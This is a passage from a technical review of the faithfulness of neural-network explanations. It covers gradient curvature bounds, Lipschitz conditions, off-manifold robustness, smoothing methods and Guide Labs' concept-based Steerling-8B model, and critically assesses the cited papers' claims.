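solves this problem, since the slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most b/4. For a network with one hidden layer, outgoing weights v_j and incoming weight vectors w_j, it follows that

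β ≤ (b/4) Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖²

With b = 0.9 and 100 units that have |v_j| = 0.1 and ‖w_j‖ = 1, β is at most 2.25. This bound is proved for one trained network and takes almost no computation. In deep networks, such bounds can be far above the true value. Sampling doesn't solve this, because it can only underestimate β. A training penalty encourages low curvature but doesn't guarantee any particular β.

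Even when β = 0, people can draw wrong conclusions from an explanation. The leaking function f₁ is linear, and its exact gradient still misleads people about which coordinates contributed.

### What a developer would have to disclose

Günther and colleagues, whose negative results covered very large function classes, also prove conditions under which explanations become informative. Gradients become informative if both their length and their rate of change are limited.

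A user rarely knows β, but an explanation can include its own limit on how fast the gradient changes. A locally stable explanation consists of the gradient at x, a radius r and a number δ, with a guarantee that the gradient changes at a rate of at most δ within that radius. The error formula then holds within the radius, with δ in place of β. Even a ReLU network can have such an explanation with δ = 0 if the radius is small enough to contain no kink, though that radius may be tiny. For small networks, interval bounds on the gradient can help prove how little it varies within a given radius.

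| Explanation | Additional information that makes it informative | What the user then learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Limits on its length and rate of change everywhere | Approximate outputs near x |
| Gradient | A limit on its length everywhere and on its rate of change within r | Approximate outputs within r |
| Counterfactual | No closer input gets a different class | The class of every input closer to x than the counterfactual |
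| Counterfactual | A limit L on the steepness of f, and the output at the counterfactual | The class of all inputs near the counterfactual |
| Anchor | Its precision is 100% | The class of practically every realistic input that satisfies the rule |
| SHAP, or an anchor below 100% | f is a decision tree of limited depth | That fewer trees are possible |

The fourth row shows why it matters whether the developer discloses the output's value or only its sign. If L = 2 and the output at the counterfactual is −0.4, every input less than 0.2 away from it also has a negative output. If the developer discloses only that the output is negative, it could be −0.0001, and almost no other input is certain to have a negative output.

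The last row gives the user much less. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can't both fit many random labels and have the average output that the SHAP scores imply. This makes the scores informative, but it doesn't establish anything about any particular input.

Even a tiny reduction in complexity is enough for an explanation to count as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which values of β are low enough for practical use. They note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. Low curvature is therefore achievable, but the class of low-curvature functions is still complex enough to classify photographs.

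Their results are proofs, with no experiments on trained networks, but they also draw a legal conclusion. They doubt that current explanations would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act without this additional information. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. If a developer supplies the information, someone still has to check that it is true.

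### Limits on steepness that hold for most inputs

A limit on steepness is easier to obtain than one on curvature, since every ReLU network has one. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, use a version that allows exceptions. A function is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if two random realistic inputs x and y at most r apart satisfy

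|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

with probability at least 1 − α. Users can estimate this probability by sampling, for networks of any size. As before, 300 successes in a row are enough for a limit of 1% on violations, with 95% confidence. The main difficulty is finding realistic inputs that are close together, which are rare in high dimensions.

The purpose of this condition is to guarantee that similar inputs get similar explanations. For integrated gradients with d features, Simpson and colleagues prove that the explanations of two inputs differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs, with the same probability, where

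λ = 3L√d · (largest distance between data points) / (smallest distance between data points)

This bound is too weak to be useful. If D is the largest distance, the theorem's limit on the difference between the explanations of two different data points is never below 3L√d · D, because the points are at least the smallest distance apart. But if the gradient's length never exceeds L, as the proof assumes, and the baseline is also a data point, no vector of integrated gradients is longer than LD, so two of them can't differ by more than 2LD, whatever the network does between the two inputs.

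A steepness limit also does little to guarantee that the plain gradient is stable. The slope of f(x) = 0.01 sin(100x) always lies between −1 and 1, so L = 1, but the slope changes sign every time x increases by about 0.03.

Computing the exact steepness limit of a large network is also hard, so Simpson and colleagues propose an indicator that is easier to compute, the stable rank, which approximates the rank of a matrix. They use the stable rank to prove a lower bound on the network's steepness. A lower bound can show that a network is steep, but certifying that it is smooth requires an upper bound. Even a much stronger bound on λ would guarantee stability but not faithfulness.

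### Robustness off the data manifold

The conditions so far treat all directions of input space alike. But people mostly read a heat map as a statement about realistic inputs, so it matters how much of the gradient describes unrealistic changes. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measure this by adding random noise u to an input x. They split the noise into a part along the data manifold and a part u_off perpendicular to it. A network is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

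E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x) · u. The ratio then equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. For the model f(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂, trained on data in which x₂ is always zero, this share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Srinivas and colleagues prove this equivalence only as the noise approaches zero. For larger noise, the result also depends on the manifold's curvature.

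Many methods for making networks robust work equally in all directions, so it isn't obvious why they should favour robustness off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a penalty on the gradient's length:

loss + λ‖∇f‖² = loss + λ‖on-manifold part‖² + λ‖off-manifold part‖²

Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder to fit the data, but shrinking the off-manifold part costs nothing. In the linear example, if x₁² averages 1 and the loss is the squared error, the penalised loss is

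(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Without the penalty, w₂ keeps its initial value of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the weights approach (0.91, 0) with enough training, which fits the data well and has no off-manifold part. With λ = 9, they approach (0.1, 0), and the predictions are a tenth of the correct values.

Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern in 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used three kinds of robust training at different strengths. They describe three regimes:

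- With weak robustness, the networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. This includes networks with no robust training at all.
- With moderate robustness, sensitivity to off-manifold noise is much lower, while on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy have hardly changed. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime Bayes-aligned, because they expect the best possible classifier to behave this way.
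- With excessive robustness, the networks also ignore realistic changes, and accuracy drops sharply.

The first regime matters most for accidental failures because it means ordinary training didn't produce this condition. The pattern was consistent across the three methods, with ten random seeds each. But it was measured on one kind of network and relies on an estimated manifold. Srinivas and colleagues offer their argument about the penalty as a plausible explanation and say a rigorous theory is still missing.

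Another experiment added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as an irrelevant distractor. An ordinary network was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training increased this difference considerably. This fits Shah and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial training reduces feature leakage.

### Whether gradients that look right are faithful

The gradients of robust networks often look like the object in the image, a property called perceptual alignment. To measure it, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, a separate image-generating network that indicates how to make a picture more typical. On CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, similarity was highest for moderately robust networks. On full-size ImageNet photographs, similarity also increased with robustness, but these tests didn't include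 excessively robust networks.

The speckled gradient of an ordinary network already describes the effect of tiny input changes exactly, so alignment doesn't make a gradient more faithful in that sense. Robust training produces a different network, and some of the conclusions people usually draw from a heat map are more likely to be true of it. For example, if little of the gradient points off the manifold, the reader is less likely to mistake sensitivity to impossible images for a reason behind the prediction.

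But resemblance to an object is a poor test of this property. The diffusion model contains no information about the classifier, so a map can score well by looking like the class without explaining the network. Judging maps by whether the highlights fall on the object, as Smilkov and colleagues did, has the same weakness. Measuring the off-manifold share of the gradient directly would be better.

Srinivas and colleagues also present a theorem that seems to connect alignment with the parts of an image that matter for its label. They divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the part that is statistically independent of the label, such as the background behind a cat or dog. According to the theorem, the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor.

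This can't be true of every distractor as they define it, because the heartbeat sensor in the brain imaging example is independent of the label, yet the best classifier uses it. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class, because its contribution then cancels when the classifier compares the classes. This independence is plausible for animals photographed in front of random backgrounds but often false for medical measurements.

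### Smoothing the explanation or the network

Users who dislike speckled maps usually smooth the explanation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that this explains a different function, which they call a surrogate. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.1, the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.5 gives about 0.16, because 42% of the noisy inputs fall below zero, where the slope is −1. This is the correct slope for the smoothed function but is far from the slope of f.

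They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, summed over the data. For most methods, which never construct the surrogate explicitly, they substitute the difference between the expected frequencies of the method's map and the plain gradient map. A map's expected frequency is high if brightness varies rapidly from pixel to pixel.

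They compared ReLU networks with otherwise identical softplus networks, using b = 0.9. These are the results for photographs in ten ImageNet classes, with all values multiplied by 10,000:

| Explanation | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
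| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network is simpler than any of the smoothed maps for the ReLU network, and it has no gap. If a developer can choose the network, smoothing the network before training is therefore better than smoothing the explanation afterwards. This doesn't help with a network that already exists, because replacing its ReLUs would produce a different network.

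The measured gap is an unreliable test of faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues list its insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but this means the gap could stay at zero even if every highlight moved from the object to the background. Guided backpropagation has a gap of 0.000 on the softplus network, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps for other networks hardly depended on the weights.

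The experiments also don't measure how much accuracy networks lose with smooth activations, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy to make the comparison fair. They note that ReLU networks usually learn faster. Their explanation of why softer activations should give smoother gradients relies on an idealised model of wide networks. They did measure two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and Grad-CAM had the largest gap in both, at 0.130 for a ResNet-50 and 0.041 for a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's gaps were 0.017 and 0.001.

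### Training networks to support their explanations

The previous conditions concern the shape of the function, but developers can also train a network for the specific test that an explanation has to pass. In their 2024 position paper, Madsen and colleagues describe a method by Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju in which an algorithm removes features it classifies as unnecessary and the network learns to predict from the rest. The explanation then describes an input the network has learned to handle. Another method removes random words during training, so that later deletion tests don't use inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Researchers have applied this method to the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture.

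Both methods make deletion tests more meaningful, but neither guarantees that an explanation will pass them. A second network trained to choose the features may learn to encode the answer in its choice, as in the self-explaining graph networks.

Other developers build the explanation into the architecture. B-cos networks, for example, use gradients as explanations but have a design meant to make those gradients interpretable. The largest such attempt so far is probably Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company trained it. (Andreas Madsen also co-wrote the 2024 position paper.)

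An automated system first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "machine learning" or a sarcastic tone. Just before the output, the model then has to express its internal state in terms of these concepts. The logit for each possible next token y is a sum,

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't cover. If "sports" contributes 2.5 to the logit for "goal", removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 2.5. This holds by construction for every input.

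The sum is exact even if the concepts have the wrong names. The company's researchers give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. They add training losses to discourage this and to keep ρ(y) small, and then measure the results, but neither property is guaranteed. The labels can also be imprecise. Evaluations of the labelling counted a concept as correct if it was at least minimally present in the text, a score of 2 out of 5.

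For a model trained to fill in masked words, each word's importance can be scored by comparing the model's output with and without that word. Inputs with missing words are normal for such a model, and each score is the exact effect of masking that word alone. But even with this training, if a review contains both "great" and "excellent" and either is enough for a positive answer, both words can score zero, although masking both would change the answer.

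Guide Labs reports that adding concepts lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale, based on models spanning a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so some of the shortfall may come from less training rather than from the concepts. These are the company's results for its own model, which, at eight billion parameters, is far smaller than the most capable models.

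### The case for post-hoc explanations

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that post-hoc methods look for structure that nothing in ordinary training encourages. They cite familiar problems with gradients and deletion tests, as well as concepts that a network encodes but never uses. They also object that two equally accurate networks can have contradictory explanations.

Most of these are good reasons why post-hoc methods lack a general guarantee, which is all the researchers claim when they are careful. The last objection is weaker, since each explanation can be true of its own network. Steerling's training fixes the list of concepts in advance, but it doesn't ensure that two training runs would give the same concept the same score.

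A post-hoc explanation can also largely meet the researchers' own standard of faithfulness. They require an explanation to predict the effect of certain changes within a stated tolerance, and training to have prepared the network for those changes. If a network was trained on noisy inputs and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the gradient predicts the effect of similar noise up to length r with an error of at most (β/2)r², even though the user computes the gradient after training. However, someone has to establish β, which the developer of an ordinary network has no reason to do.

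In their 2024 position paper, Madsen and colleagues criticise both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable networks, but they also give practical arguments for post-hoc methods. Many companies lack the expertise to build an interpretable network, so they use existing models, even to assess loans and insurance risks. Post-hoc explanations can also be useful without a guarantee of faithfulness if someone tests them independently. In drug discovery, for example, a heat map of a genetic sequence may suggest a hypothesis that scientists can then test in the laboratory.

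The paper also notes that networks with built-in explanations are often only partly interpretable. In some older language models, for example, attention weights show which internal representations the model uses, but not reliably which words matter, because earlier layers may have mixed information from several words. Steerling has a similar limitation. Its concepts explain the last step before the output, but an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. To learn how the model classified a text as being about sports, someone would still need a post-hoc explanation of that transformer.
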